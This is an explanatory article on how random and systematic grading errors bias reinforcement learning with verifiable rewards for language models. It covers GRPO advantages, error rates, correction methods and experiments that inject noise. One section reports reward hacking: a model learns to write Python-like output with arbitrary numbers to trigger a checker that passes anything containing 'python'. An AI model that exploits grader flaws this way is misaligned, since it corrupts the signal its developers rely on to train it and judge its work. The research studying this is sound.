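# How unmeasured reward noise biases reinforcement learning toward lucky or fast solutions

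## How a noisy grade becomes a change in the model

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts and making the ones that scored well more likely. Developers of large language models use it especially for mathematics and programming, because software can score the attempts by comparing a final answer with an answer key or running a program against a set of tests. If the same attempt can get different scores when graded more than once, the scores contain random error, called reward noise, and the model may learn whatever happened to score well. Developers can't tell how large the problem is if they grade each attempt only once.

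The policy is the model in training, seen as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. A rollout is one sampled answer, or one complete attempt at a task. The grader, which many papers call the "verifier", is whatever assigns the reward. It may be a set of unit tests, an answer checker or another language model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) means training a language model on automatic checks of its answers. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced that name for a recipe that used a checking function instead of a reward model, the neural network that earlier methods had used to predict a score.

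Suppose the policy writes a program that needs eight seconds to get through its tests on a quiet machine. The grader stops every program after ten seconds, the training time limit in *Code-A1* (2026), which trains one model to write code and another to write tests. On the first grading, the program finishes and earns a 1. On the second, other jobs compete for the same processor, the unchanged program needs eleven seconds, and the grader records a 0.

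Running times can vary widely on machines that are also doing other work. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ranked programs by speed against a fixed leaderboard of human solutions. When they reran unchanged code on the same tests, using the kind of machine that also runs the training, its place in the ranking moved by 41.2 percentage points on average. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (KwaiKAT Team, 2026) describes timeouts in a real training run. Software environments for the tests filled about 95% of the disks at peak times, the machines were clearing space almost continuously, and timeouts made 6–7% of all rollouts invalid.

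### From the grade to the update

RLVR uses the 0 directly in training. The policy gets a prompt, such as a programming exercise, and produces a group of rollouts. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a study of noisy checkers, used groups of eight in its code experiments. The grader gives each rollout a reward, and the training algorithm uses the rewards to update the model's parameters.

The oldest rule for that last step, REINFORCE, is short enough to write out. For a prompt x, a sampled answer y and a reward r, it changes the parameters θ by

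change in θ = α × (r − b) × ∇ log π(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives the answer, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in which a small change in the parameters raises that probability fastest. The step size is α, and b is a baseline, a typical reward used for comparison. The update makes the answer more likely if its reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below, in proportion to the gap. The baseline must not depend on the answer. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same rule for software agents, summed over every action in an attempt.

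Much RLVR work uses a descendant of this rule, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It takes its baseline from the other answers to the same prompt. For the i-th answer in a group, the advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

and this number takes the place of (r − b). (GRPO also has a cap, called clipping, on how far one update may change a token's probability.) *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question and gave every token of an answer the same advantage, so a program that fails has all its lines pushed down together, the good ones included.

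The true reward is the score an error-free grader would give, and the observed reward is the score the grader actually gave. To apply this formula to the busy machine example, suppose four of eight programs are correct and one of those four times out by accident.

| Programs in the group | True reward | Advantage without the error | Observed reward | Advantage with the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
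| 3 correct, all pass | 1 | +1.00 | 1 | +1.29 |
| 1 correct, times out | 1 | +1.00 | 0 | −0.77 |
| 4 wrong, all fail | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.77 |

The unlucky program now gets the same push as the wrong ones. Because of the error, the three correct programs that passed also get a stronger push than they would have had, and the wrong ones get a weaker one. If those three share a trait, such as being quick, the update strengthens that trait too.

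A grading mistake can have a larger effect in a lopsided group. When one program out of eight passes, its advantage is +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. If that lone pass is a mistake, a wrong program is reinforced more than two and a half times as strongly as a correct one in an evenly split group. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that when nearly all answers pass or nearly all fail, the standard deviation is small, and dividing by it makes the advantage large. Some variants of GRPO drop the division for this sort of reason but still compare each reward with the group mean.

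If instead the only correct program of the eight times out, all eight rewards are 0, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from the prompt. *Code-A1* relies on this when its test machine stays unresponsive after five retries. It gives the sample a reward of 0, on the reasoning that the whole group will share that 0 and no update will follow. By the formula, this protection works only when the failure affects the whole group. If only one rollout of eight fails, the result is the table above.

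### Two error rates

A pass-or-fail grader can make two kinds of error. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that pass, and the false negative rate is the share of correct answers that fail. Suppose that out of 1,000 rollouts, 40 of the 400 correct ones fail and 30 of the 600 wrong ones pass. The false negative rate is then 10% and the false positive rate is 5%. Subtracting both rates from one gives J, here 0.85, which measures how well the grader tells correct answers from wrong ones. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), on rewards for coding agents, states that false positives reinforce incorrect behaviour in training and false negatives penalize correct behaviour.

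Both rates depend on what the designer counts as the true reward. If the designer wants a correct program that finishes within ten seconds on a given machine, then 0 is the right grade for a correct program that takes fourteen seconds there. If the designer wanted only a correct program and added the limit to keep slow programs from delaying training, the same 0 is a false negative. Gupta and Joshi (2026) raise the same point about mathematics in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grading errors. A right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive if the designer meant to reward valid reasoning.

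Finding the true reward is also laborious. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) counts a passing patch as a false positive only if two language models judge it wrong and a script then runs it and demonstrates the wrong behaviour. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) needs less work because it estimates one pair of error rates from a small set of labelled answers and applies them to everything. But the same rate can describe different patterns of error. A false negative rate of 10% may mean either that every correct answer fails one time in ten or that one correct answer in ten fails every time.

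### Three kinds of error

For training, that difference can matter more than the rate.

**Uniform error** affects all answers of the same true quality at the same rate. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines random noise this way, as error that is independent of both the prompt and the answer, given the true reward. The two error rates then stay constant throughout training because, for a given true quality, what the model writes doesn't change the chance of an error. Most experiments on noisy rewards create uniform error by flipping grades at random. Pure examples are probably rare outside experiments. Crashes that hit rollouts at random would qualify, but an overloaded machine is likely to kill long-running programs first.

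The rate of **response-dependent error** varies with some property of the answer, such as its running time or format. For example, two correct programs might take two and nine seconds under the ten-second limit. On a machine that is sometimes busy, the two-second program always passes, while the nine-second one passes perhaps six times in ten. Both have a true reward of 1, but training will still shift the policy toward the faster one.

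An **exploitable error** is a repeatable grading mistake in the answer's favour that the model can learn to trigger. Egashira and colleagues created one by altering a checker for arithmetic problems so that it accepted any output containing the word "python". The model learned to write Python-like code followed by an output block with an arbitrary number, rather than simply adding the word to its usual working, and its arithmetic collapsed. As a model learns to trigger such an error, the grader's false positive rate rises, even if it was tiny at the start.

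A grader can repeat an error without the model exploiting it. Ordinary test suites accept some wrong programs every time, and *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two public coding benchmarks in which 25–28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. Unlike flips redrawn on every attempt, these errors do not average out. Yet in the paper's own training runs on a leaky suite, the amount of wrongly rewarded code stayed flat. According to Gupta and Joshi, exploitation depends on whether the policy can produce the behavior that triggers the error often enough for training to reinforce it.

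### Regrading a fixed set of answers

Grading each answer only once cannot separate noise from quality. If 500 of 1,000 answers pass, the set could contain 500 answers that always pass and 500 that never do, or 1,000 that each pass half the time, and the records would look the same. The basic way to measure the noise is to grade each answer in a fixed set several times under training conditions and count how often the verdict changes. For an answer that passes with probability p, two gradings disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 18% when p is 0.9.

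When preparing training tasks from real software repositories, Li and colleagues ran each task's reference solution three times, with different random seeds and test orders, and discarded the task if the verdicts differed. That removed 6.8% of the candidate tasks from one source and 9.4% from another. Most of the tasks discarded from the first source had tests that depended on accidents such as the order in which Python iterates over a set, or on an unstated time zone. The filter is useful but coarse, because a reference solution that passes nine times in ten still gets three identical verdicts 73% of the time. It also tests only the reference solution, which may run faster than the policy's own answers or exercise different code.

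Regrading can also show that grades are mostly stable. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, reran 1,929 recorded evaluations of coding agents, each three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of one. Only 2 gave split verdicts across the three runs with four processors, and both came from the same task. Reducing the processor time changed the majority verdict on those same 2 and no others. None of the runs hit a time limit, which may be the main reason the reduction had so little effect, since a slow machine cannot change a verdict unless something cuts the program off.

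For 23 evaluations, all six reruns agreed with each other but contradicted the original verdict. Nine of these involved tests that fetch a web address, which the isolated reruns could not reach, and seven followed a revision of the list of required tests. Reruns on one machine on one day miss these differences, so a fair measurement of the noise has to cover the range of machines and conditions used in training.

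Regrading also fails to catch a mistake that the grader makes every time. Ding and colleagues reconstructed a grader that ran offline with only the software packages that the reference solution needed. They tested it on 11 tasks chosen because missing packages were likely to cause errors, and the reference solution passed every time. Of 15 alternative solutions that the official grader had accepted, 6 failed all three runs, and all 6 passed once the missing packages were available. Three identical zeros look like a reliable grade, so the error shows up only when they are compared with a better judgement of the answer.

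### Where bias can enter

Regrading measures the amount of noise, but the effect on training depends on whether the error changes which answer earns more on average or only makes the average harder to estimate. Under uniform error at the rates above, a correct answer earns 0.90 on average and a wrong one 0.05, so any single grade may mislead, but more grades show the right order. By contrast, the nine-second program earns 0.6 on average and the two-second program 1.0, and more grading only makes that gap more certain. In the "python" case, an output with the keyword earns 1.0 whether or not the sum is right, which is more than an ordinary attempt earns on average if it is sometimes wrong.

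An error in the grader's average rewards would remain even if training used unlimited samples and very small updates. The learning rule can add its own bias even when those averages rank answers correctly, because it learns from a few samples at a time and each update changes which answers the policy samples next. An answer that passes by luck becomes more common, while an equally good one that fails by bad luck becomes rarer, leaving fewer rollouts that could correct the mistake.

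After training, someone chooses among the trained models, or among saved copies of one model, usually by score. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) contrasts training, which averages noisy rewards over a group before each update, with picking the highest-graded of several sampled answers. Candidates are closest together at the top of the ranking, so noise most easily decides between them there. The same applies to picking a model, where scores are noisy enough for it to matter. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts by three models at a benchmark of real software bugs. The success rate from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they counted, which is as large as many of the 2–3 point improvements that papers report.

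## When random errors leave the best answer unchanged

Random grading mistakes slow training, but they need not change which answers it favours. If both error rates are the same for every kind of answer, we can calculate when better answers still earn more reward on average.

Suppose a model has two approaches to a programming exercise. Approach A produces a correct program 60% of the time and approach B 50% of the time. The grader passes 5% of wrong programs and fails 20% of correct ones, whichever approach produced them. Out of 100 programs written with approach A, on average 48 of the 60 correct ones and 2 of the 40 wrong ones pass, so the observed pass rate is 50%. For approach B, 40 correct programs and 2.5 wrong ones pass, or 42.5%. Both pass rates are lower than the true success rates, and the gap has shrunk from 10 points to 7.5, but approach A still scores higher.

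The general rule comes from adding up the two ways to pass. If a share q of the answers is correct, then q is also the average true reward, and

expected observed reward = false positive rate × (1 − q) + (1 − false negative rate) × q = false positive rate + J × q

With these error rates, J is 1 − 0.05 − 0.20 = 0.75. Because J is positive, multiplying every true reward by it and adding the same constant cannot change their order. If J were 0, the differences between rewards would disappear, and if it were negative, their order would reverse.

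| False positive rate | False negative rate | J | A (truly 60%) appears as | B (truly 50%) appears as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 0.75 | 50% | 42.5% |
| 30% | 40% | 0.30 | 48% | 45% |
| 40% | 60% | 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 60% | 70% | −0.30 | 42% | 45% |

J is also the pass rate of correct answers minus the pass rate of wrong ones, here 80% minus 5%. Statisticians call it Youden's index, after a 1950 paper. Real graders tend to have an average J well above zero. Gupta and Joshi report that, on 500 competition mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, for a J of about 0.90. A language model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of about 0.50. If those errors fell evenly on all answers, both graders would preserve the ranking.

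### The effect on the update

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which cancels the constant in the formula and leaves J. It then divides by the standard deviation, which noise also changes. *Rate or Fate?* derives that a correct answer's average advantage exceeds a wrong answer's by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. If half the answers are correct, this gap is 2.00 with a perfect grader and 1.52 with the grader above. If 95% are correct, the gap is 4.59 with the perfect grader but only 1.76 with the noisy one. Clean rewards would hardly vary at that point, but false negatives keep σ large. So uniform noise weakens the signal most on prompts the model has nearly mastered.

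The same paper tracks the share of wrong answers during training, treating each prompt separately and averaging over many samples. Whenever J is positive, that share falls towards zero, so noise slows learning without changing the end result. The slowdown grows as fewer errors remain. Late in training, the share of wrong answers falls as the inverse square of training time with a perfect grader, but only as the inverse of training time if there are any false negatives. Cutting the remaining errors tenfold then takes ten times as much training with false negatives, compared with about three times as much with a perfect grader.

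By contrast, *Noise-corrected GRPO* proves that noise leads to strictly lower final accuracy, even when J is above zero. The results differ because its training objective includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model (the Kullback–Leibler, or KL, penalty). Training settles where the pull of the reward balances this penalty, and noise weakens the pull but not the penalty.

How much accuracy the noise removes depends on the weight of the penalty. For a starting model that is right half the time, with the same 5% and 20% error rates and a weight of 1, the paper's formula gives a final accuracy of about 83% with the noisy grader and close to 100% with a clean one. With a weight of 0.1, the noisy result is within one in a million of 100%. The formula assumes that training fully optimizes its objective at each step, which real training doesn't do. When noisy runs with a light penalty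 finish with lower accuracy, training probably ended too soon. Gupta and Joshi likewise attribute the conflict to the experiments' fixed training budget and KL penalty, which the other analysis left out.

### Correcting for known error rates

If the error rates are known, it is possible to undo their effect on the average. Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, worked this out for reinforcement learning in general, with noisy robot sensors and inconsistent human instructors among their examples. They described the noise with a confusion matrix, a table in which each row is a true reward and each column is an observed one. For the grader above, it is:

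| | Observed fail | Observed pass |
|---|---|---|
| Truly wrong | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Truly correct | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The determinant of this matrix, 0.95 × 0.80 − 0.05 × 0.20, is 0.75, the same number as J. The corrected reward solves the expected-reward formula for the true reward:

corrected reward = (observed reward − false positive rate) / J

The correction turns a pass into 0.95/0.75 = 1.267 and a fail into −0.05/0.75 = −0.067. A correct answer then earns 0.80 × 1.267 + 0.20 × (−0.067) = 1 on average, and a wrong one earns 0.05 × 1.267 + 0.95 × (−0.067) = 0. Individual corrected rewards are still wrong, but their averages are exactly right. For rewards with more than two levels, the correction multiplies the list of reward values by the inverse of the matrix. Wang and colleagues handled continuous rewards by dividing their range into intervals, with 17 for a pendulum-balancing task.

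They proved a convergence theorem for Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation and refines the estimates after every step. With corrected rewards and a known matrix, the estimates converge to the right values with probability one. The theorem requires a finite number of situations and actions. The step sizes must also shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, so that learning can overcome any early mistake, and fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite, so that the noise averages out. RLVR uses a different learning rule and does not normally run for an unlimited time, so the theorem can guide expectations there but does not guarantee convergence.

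Getting correct averages from a noisy grader takes more data. The number of samples that guarantees a near-optimal policy grows by a factor of up to 1/det(C)², where C is the confusion matrix. That factor is 1.8 for a J of 0.75, 4 for 0.5 and 100 for 0.1. This is an upper bound, but a simple calculation gives nearly the same factor. Separating approach A from approach B by two standard errors takes about 196 graded answers from each with a perfect grader and about 352 with the noisy one. With both error rates at 45%, the observed pass rates would be 51% and 50%, and separating them would take about 20,000 answers from each.

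The correction does not avoid this problem, because it scales up the noise along with the signal. With both error rates at 45%, the corrected reward is 5.5 for a pass and −4.5 for a fail, so every update combines large numbers that mostly cancel. Wang and colleagues proved that the corrected reward's variance is always at least as high as the true reward's, with an upper limit that grows as 1/J². They suggested blending corrected and uncorrected rewards, which reduces variance but adds some bias.

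### Estimating the error rates

The theorem assumes that the matrix is known, but in practice Wang and colleagues estimated it during training. For each combination of situation and action, they collected the observed rewards, took the most common one as the true reward, and counted how often the others differed from it.

This works only if the true reward is deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same situation always deserves the same reward. Suppose an action is rewarded in 80% of observations. The observations would look the same whether the action always deserves the reward and grading errors remove it 20% of the time, or it deserves the reward only 80% of the time and the grader makes no errors.

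A finished program satisfies the condition because it is either correct or not, and regrading it several times would supply the votes. An approach that produces a correct program 60% of the time does not satisfy it, so pooling the grades of all the programs that use the approach would mix the model's mistakes with the grader's. Most of the grades must also be right. If a grader rejects some kind of correct answer more than half the time, a majority vote would mark that answer wrong and discard the occasional correct grade.

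In experiments on five Atari games, correcting the rewards with a known matrix raised the average score by 70% at the lowest noise level reported, and using an estimated matrix raised it by 85%. At an intermediate level, the gains were 120% and 81%. Only three policies were trained per game, so it probably means little which matrix did better at each level. Correction did not always help. In *Seaquest* at the intermediate level, policies trained with the estimated matrix scored 262, while those trained on uncorrected rewards scored 409.

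A simpler game in the same paper shows that a positive J does not always preserve the ranking. The player balances a pole on a cart and earns +1 for every step until the pole falls, up to 200 steps. The noise turned some of these rewards into −1. When it flips 70% of them, an average step earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so the player maximizes the observed reward by dropping the pole as soon as possible. J is still 0.3 because there are no false positives. One of the learning methods scored 11.8 without correction and 195.2 with it. The constant in the expected-reward formula cancels only if every option collects the same number of rewards. That holds when each answer gets one grade, but it may fail when an agent earns rewards along the way and can choose how long to continue.

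### Without assumptions, no correction works

All of this depends on the errors following a fixed matrix. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) had already proved a "no free lunch" theorem for errors that may follow any pattern. The theorem shows that any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy, where regret is the true reward a policy loses compared with the best possible policy.

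One of their examples is a robot that observes a high reward for standing in the shower. The reading may be corrupt, in which case the robot should do something else, such as baking cakes. But the high reward for baking may be the corrupt one, and the shower may really be good. Further observation can't settle the matter, because any pattern of observed rewards is consistent with a world where they are accurate and one where they are the reverse of the truth.

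Wang and colleagues note that their results do not contradict the theorem, because they assume that rewards flip randomly with fixed probabilities, a strong assumption that rules out most such worlds. More recent work has relaxed other parts of their method. Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2025), in *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, trained a neural network to predict the whole distribution of observed rewards for each action and situation. Their method then replaces each observed reward with a corrected one based on the most likely value. The network can apply what it learns about one situation to similar ones, which is not possible when keeping a separate count for every case. The method also does not require knowing in advance how many levels the reward has. It had the highest return, or came within 5% of it, in 44 of 48 tests, compared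 with 11 for the best earlier method.

They still assumed that the distribution of the observed reward depends only on the true reward. Under this assumption, two correct answers are equally likely to be rejected, however different they are.

### Corrections for GRPO

The plain correction has no effect in GRPO, because standardizing removes any shift or stretch that applies to the whole group. For example, if four answers in a group of eight pass, the passing answers get a corrected reward of 1.267 and the failing ones get −0.067. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.667, so the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as with uncorrected rewards of 1 and 0.

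*Noise-corrected GRPO* avoids this by dividing the corrected rewards by an estimate of the standard deviation that clean rewards would have had. It bases the estimate on the variance of the corrected rewards, minus the part that the grading noise must have added. For Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation, the plain correction is enough. But with one pair of error rates for the whole dataset, that correction just multiplies every advantage by 1/J. The reward was already pulling in the right direction, so only the strength of its pull changes. If J is 0.75, this has the same effect on the balance between reward and KL penalty as cutting the penalty's weight by a quarter.

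To estimate the error rates, the paper takes correct answers to held-out problems, spoils half of them by changing numbers or adding bugs, and checks how the reward model grades both halves. The number of labelled answers needed also grows as 1/J². By the paper's bound, estimating J to within 10% takes about 1,560 correct and 1,560 wrong answers if J is 0.75, and ten times as many if J is 0.24. A policy's wrong answers during training may also be harder to spot than the spoiled ones, which would make the estimated false positive rate too low.

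With two existing reward models on grade-school mathematics, the correction raised the accuracy of two small language models trained with Dr. GRPO by 2.3 to 6.7 percentage points. For code, the reward model had a false positive rate of 53% and a J of 0.24. Accuracy on code rose from 9.0% to 10.5% for one model and from 8.55% to 8.68% for the other.

The paper's results for standard GRPO give some idea of how reliable these gains are. One version corrects the rewards but omits the adjustment to the standard deviation, and by the paper's own algebra it should train just like the uncorrected version. With one reward model, it scored 72.8% and the uncorrected version scored 76.5%. This 3.7-point gap probably comes from variation between training runs, although the paper presents it as evidence that the adjustment is necessary. In the same test, the full correction beat no correction by 2.7 points,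 which is less than that gap.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer two corrections for GRPO in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. The "backward" version is the corrected reward described above. The "forward" version reweights the terms of the update so that its expected direction matches that of an update with noise-free rewards. It needs only the false negative rate, which makes it more stable when the noise is heavy. To estimate that rate during training, the team has a small language model recheck some of the answers that a rule-based checker rejected. This can catch errors such as marking 12/36 wrong because the answer key says 1/3. According to Gupta and Joshi, about 10% of rejections are sent for review, and the gain with real graders is 1.2 to 2.8 points.

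Neither group's correction works when the answer keys are wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested existing improvements to RLVR on data with truly incorrect labels and found that they did no better than basic GRPO. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed on such data even when it used the true error rates.

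If one question in five has a wrong key, the average false negative rate is about 20%, as in the opening example. But the errors are concentrated on those questions, where every correct answer is marked wrong. If 30% of the model's wrong answers to such a question happen to match the key, the formula gives J = 1 − 0.30 − 1 = −0.30, and training pushes the model towards the key's wrong answer. Dividing by the dataset's average J of 0.75 makes this push a third stronger.

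### When the error rates differ

The same reversal can happen between two approaches to a single prompt. Suppose that approach A keeps its 20% false negative rate, but the grader fails only 2% of correct programs from approach B. A's expected reward is still 50%, while B's is 0.05 × 0.50 + 0.98 × 0.50 = 51.5%, so training would favour the worse approach even with perfect averages. With these numbers, the order flips once B's false negative rate drops below 5%. False positives can also reverse the order. If both approaches have the 20% false negative rate, B overtakes A once the grader accepts more than 20% of B's wrong programs.

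The claim that random errors leave the best answer unchanged depends on equal error rates, a new random error each time an answer is graded, an update that is linear in the reward, and enough samples.

Equal error rates are the least realistic of these conditions. Gupta and Joshi's survey describes an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% of which were correct and had mostly been rejected over language, formatting or notation. Such errors depend on the response, as do timeouts that hit slow programs. Error rates can also vary with difficulty. One language-model judge that worked without an answer key rejected 49% of correct answers on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest. The survey also reports that the share of wrong answers such a judge caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model it was judging grew stronger, so a J measured before training can be badly out of date by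 the end. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, a model learned to answer in Chinese because the checker rejected English. The Chinese answers could be just as correct, so this bias didn't necessarily make the model worse.

If errors are independent from one grading to the next, a majority vote can fix a reversal caused by unequal error rates. When each program is graded three times and gets the verdict that comes up at least twice, A's false negative rate drops from 20% to 10.4%, B's from 2% to 0.1%, and the false positive rate from 5% to 0.7%. A's measured success rate is then 54.1% and B's is 50.3%, which is the right order. Averaging the three grades would have left the reversal in place. Voting cannot correct mistakes that repeat at every grading, and it increases the error rate for correct answers that are rejected more than half the time. Mistakes may also be correlated within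 a group. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures across eight rollouts, though part of it may only reflect how hard the prompt was.

Linearity matters because the formula describes average rewards, and training may respond to something else. With pass-or-fail rewards, GRPO's advantages are not linear in the whole group's rewards, but a pass always gets a higher advantage than a fail, so answers that pass more often still get higher advantages on average. The same is not guaranteed for scores on a scale. Suppose one program always scores 0.6 and another scores 0.9 or 0.1 with equal chance, which averages 0.5. If training reinforces only answers that score above 0.8, it will favour the second program, whose scores are more variable but lower on average.

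The formula also doesn't give the number of answers needed for the averages to show. Under the uniform noise of the opening example, the worse approach B gets more passes than A in 28% of groups with four programs from each approach. With a perfect grader, it would still do so in 26%, so at this scale most of the luck comes from which programs the model happens to write. More rollouts should reduce the luck from both sampling and grading errors, and if noise only slowed learning, enough rollouts would close the gap to clean training. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested that prediction on two small models with injected errors, and the accuracy gap persisted even with many more rollouts per prompt.

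## What injected grading errors do to language models

To find out how much noise a model tolerates, researchers change some of a good grader's verdicts at a known rate during training, then score the trained model with the original grader. The results range from almost no drop in performance to total collapse, sometimes at the same J.

### Reversing a whole group's grades

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters, on 374 short Python exercises from the MBPP collection. Each exercise has three unit tests, and a program's reward is the share of tests it passes. GRPO compared 16 programs per prompt. The noise reversed test results with probability p, with a new random draw each time a prompt came up.

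In the main experiment, one draw decided for the whole group, so either all 48 test results were reversed or none were. Suppose the group's mean reward is m. Reversal turns a reward of r into 1 − r and the mean into 1 − m, so a program's distance from the mean goes from r − m to (1 − r) − (1 − m) = −(r − m). The standard deviation stays the same. Every advantage A therefore keeps its size and changes sign, which gives

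expected advantage = (1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A

At 20% noise, one in five groups pushes the model in exactly the wrong direction, and the average push is 60% as strong as with a perfect grader. At 50% noise, the average push is zero.

The table gives the average score on 90 held-out exercises over the last two evaluations that all runs shared, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

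| Groups reversed | Average push (1 − 2p) | Runs | Score | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 4 | 0.890 | |
| 5% | 0.9 | 3 | 0.882 | −0.8 [−4.3, +2.7] |
| 10% | 0.8 | 6 | 0.884 | −0.6 [−3.0, +1.8] |
| 20% | 0.6 | 4 | 0.884 | −0.6 [−2.9, +1.8] |
| 30% | 0.4 | 4 | 0.870 | −2.0 [−4.2, +0.2] |
| 40% | 0.2 | 4 | 0.806 | −8.4 [−13.1, −3.8] |
| 50% | 0 | 4 | 0.355 | −53.5 [−107.3, +0.3] |

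The measured losses are small up to 20% noise and modest at 30%, but the intervals are wide. At 20% noise, the data are consistent with both no loss and a loss of almost three points. The intervals also account only for variation between training runs, not for the choice of those 90 exercises.

At 40% noise, the share of programs that passed all three tests fell from 81.4% to 75.6% in the two runs with this measurement. The chance that at least one of 16 attempts passed stayed at 89.4%, so the model could still solve the same exercises, but less reliably.

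The 1 − 2p rule is exact only if every answer in the group contains a program. An answer without a properly marked code block got −0.25 regardless of the noise. Even at 50% noise, when good and bad programs both got 0.5 on average, writing some program was rewarded more than writing none. Early answers often hit the length limit before they were complete, so some of the improvement from the untrained model's 0.487 may come from learning to finish.

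Clipping can also stop true and reversed grades from cancelling. In these runs, GRPO stopped pushing a token's probability up once it was 28% above its value at sampling. Past that point, a positive advantage has no further effect, while a negative one still pushes the probability down at full strength. Together they pull the probability back towards the permitted range.

A small check on multiple-choice science questions, with a different training algorithm and one run per setting, gave similar results. The best scores were 0.600 without noise and 0.603 with 30% of groups reversed.

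### Reversing single programs or tests

The same paper compared this pattern with three finer ones at a noise rate of 10%. The finer patterns reversed one test's results for all 16 programs, all of one program's results, or individual results. The table shows final scores for Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B, another open model, with the number of runs in brackets.

| What one draw reverses | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
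|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean grader) | 0.884 (4) | 0.884 (3) |
| The whole group | 0.883 (6) | 0.895 (3) |
| One test for all programs | 0.881 (2) | 0.869 (1) |
| All tests of one program | 0.863 (2) | 0.835 (1) |
| A single test result | 0.852 (2) | 0.864 (1) |

A program's average reward is the same under all four patterns, but the comparisons within a group differ. Suppose all 16 programs in a group are correct. If the whole group's grades are reversed, every program gets zero, so there is no update. If each grade has its own 10% chance of reversal, at least one is reversed in 81% of such groups. When exactly one is, that program gets an advantage of −3.87 and each of the others gets +0.26, although all are equally good. These errors cancel over many groups because every program's grade is equally likely to be reversed, but they add random movement to the training. They also become more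 common as the model improves and more groups are entirely correct.

The gaps between patterns, which reach six points for GLM4, rest on very few runs, and another experiment in the paper gives an idea of how much a single run can vary. For each group, one draw decided whether to turn all passes into fails, and a separate draw decided whether to turn all fails into passes. If only one of these happens, all rewards in the group become equal and the model learns nothing from it. If both happen, the advantages change sign. Training with 15% false negatives and 50% false positives should therefore work practically the same as training with the rates swapped. The best scores of those two runs were 0.886 and 0.860, so luck alone can produce a gap of 2.6 points. Still, both models did worse with the finer noise, as the calculation would suggest.

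### Learning speed and J

That design cannot show which kind of error does more harm, because swapping the rates changes nothing. *Rate or Fate?* avoids this problem by reversing the verdict on each answer separately. It trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems for 1,410 steps, with no KL penalty and five runs per setting. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on the first attempt.

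| False positive rate | False negative rate | J | Solved after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The improvement over a fixed number of steps shrank roughly in line with J. A J of just −0.1 wiped out the model's ability. The paper suggests that J may have dropped further during that run, because a deteriorating model tends to write longer answers, and answers over the length limit automatically scored 0.

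At a J of 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives. The paper cites this as support for its convergence result, but that result suggests the opposite, because it predicts that false negatives slow progress late in training. The two are consistent if the harm from each type of error depends on how good the model already is.

For a prompt that the model gets right 12.8% of the time, with groups of eight, a correct answer's average advantage exceeds a wrong one's by about 0.75 if the grader has a 70% false negative rate and no false positives. The gap is about 0.60 if it has a 70% false positive rate and no false negatives. With false negatives, few answers pass, but all that do are correct, and each gets a large advantage because passes are rare. With false positives, most of the group passes, and a correct answer gets the same small advantage as the wrong answers that pass.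 For a prompt that the model gets right 95% of the time, the order reverses, and the gap is about 0.59 with false negatives and 0.78 with false positives. This experiment took place almost entirely in the early phase, where false positives hurt more.

### Different losses at the same J

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper than the Summit*, chose questions at random and reversed the grade of every answer to them. They trained with PPO, an older method from which GRPO takes its clipping. Gupta and Joshi report that with grades reversed on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on 500 competition mathematics problems rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without noise. The low starting score suggests that part of the gain came from learning to give answers in a form the checker accepts. With grades reversed on 50% of questions, the model did not learn.

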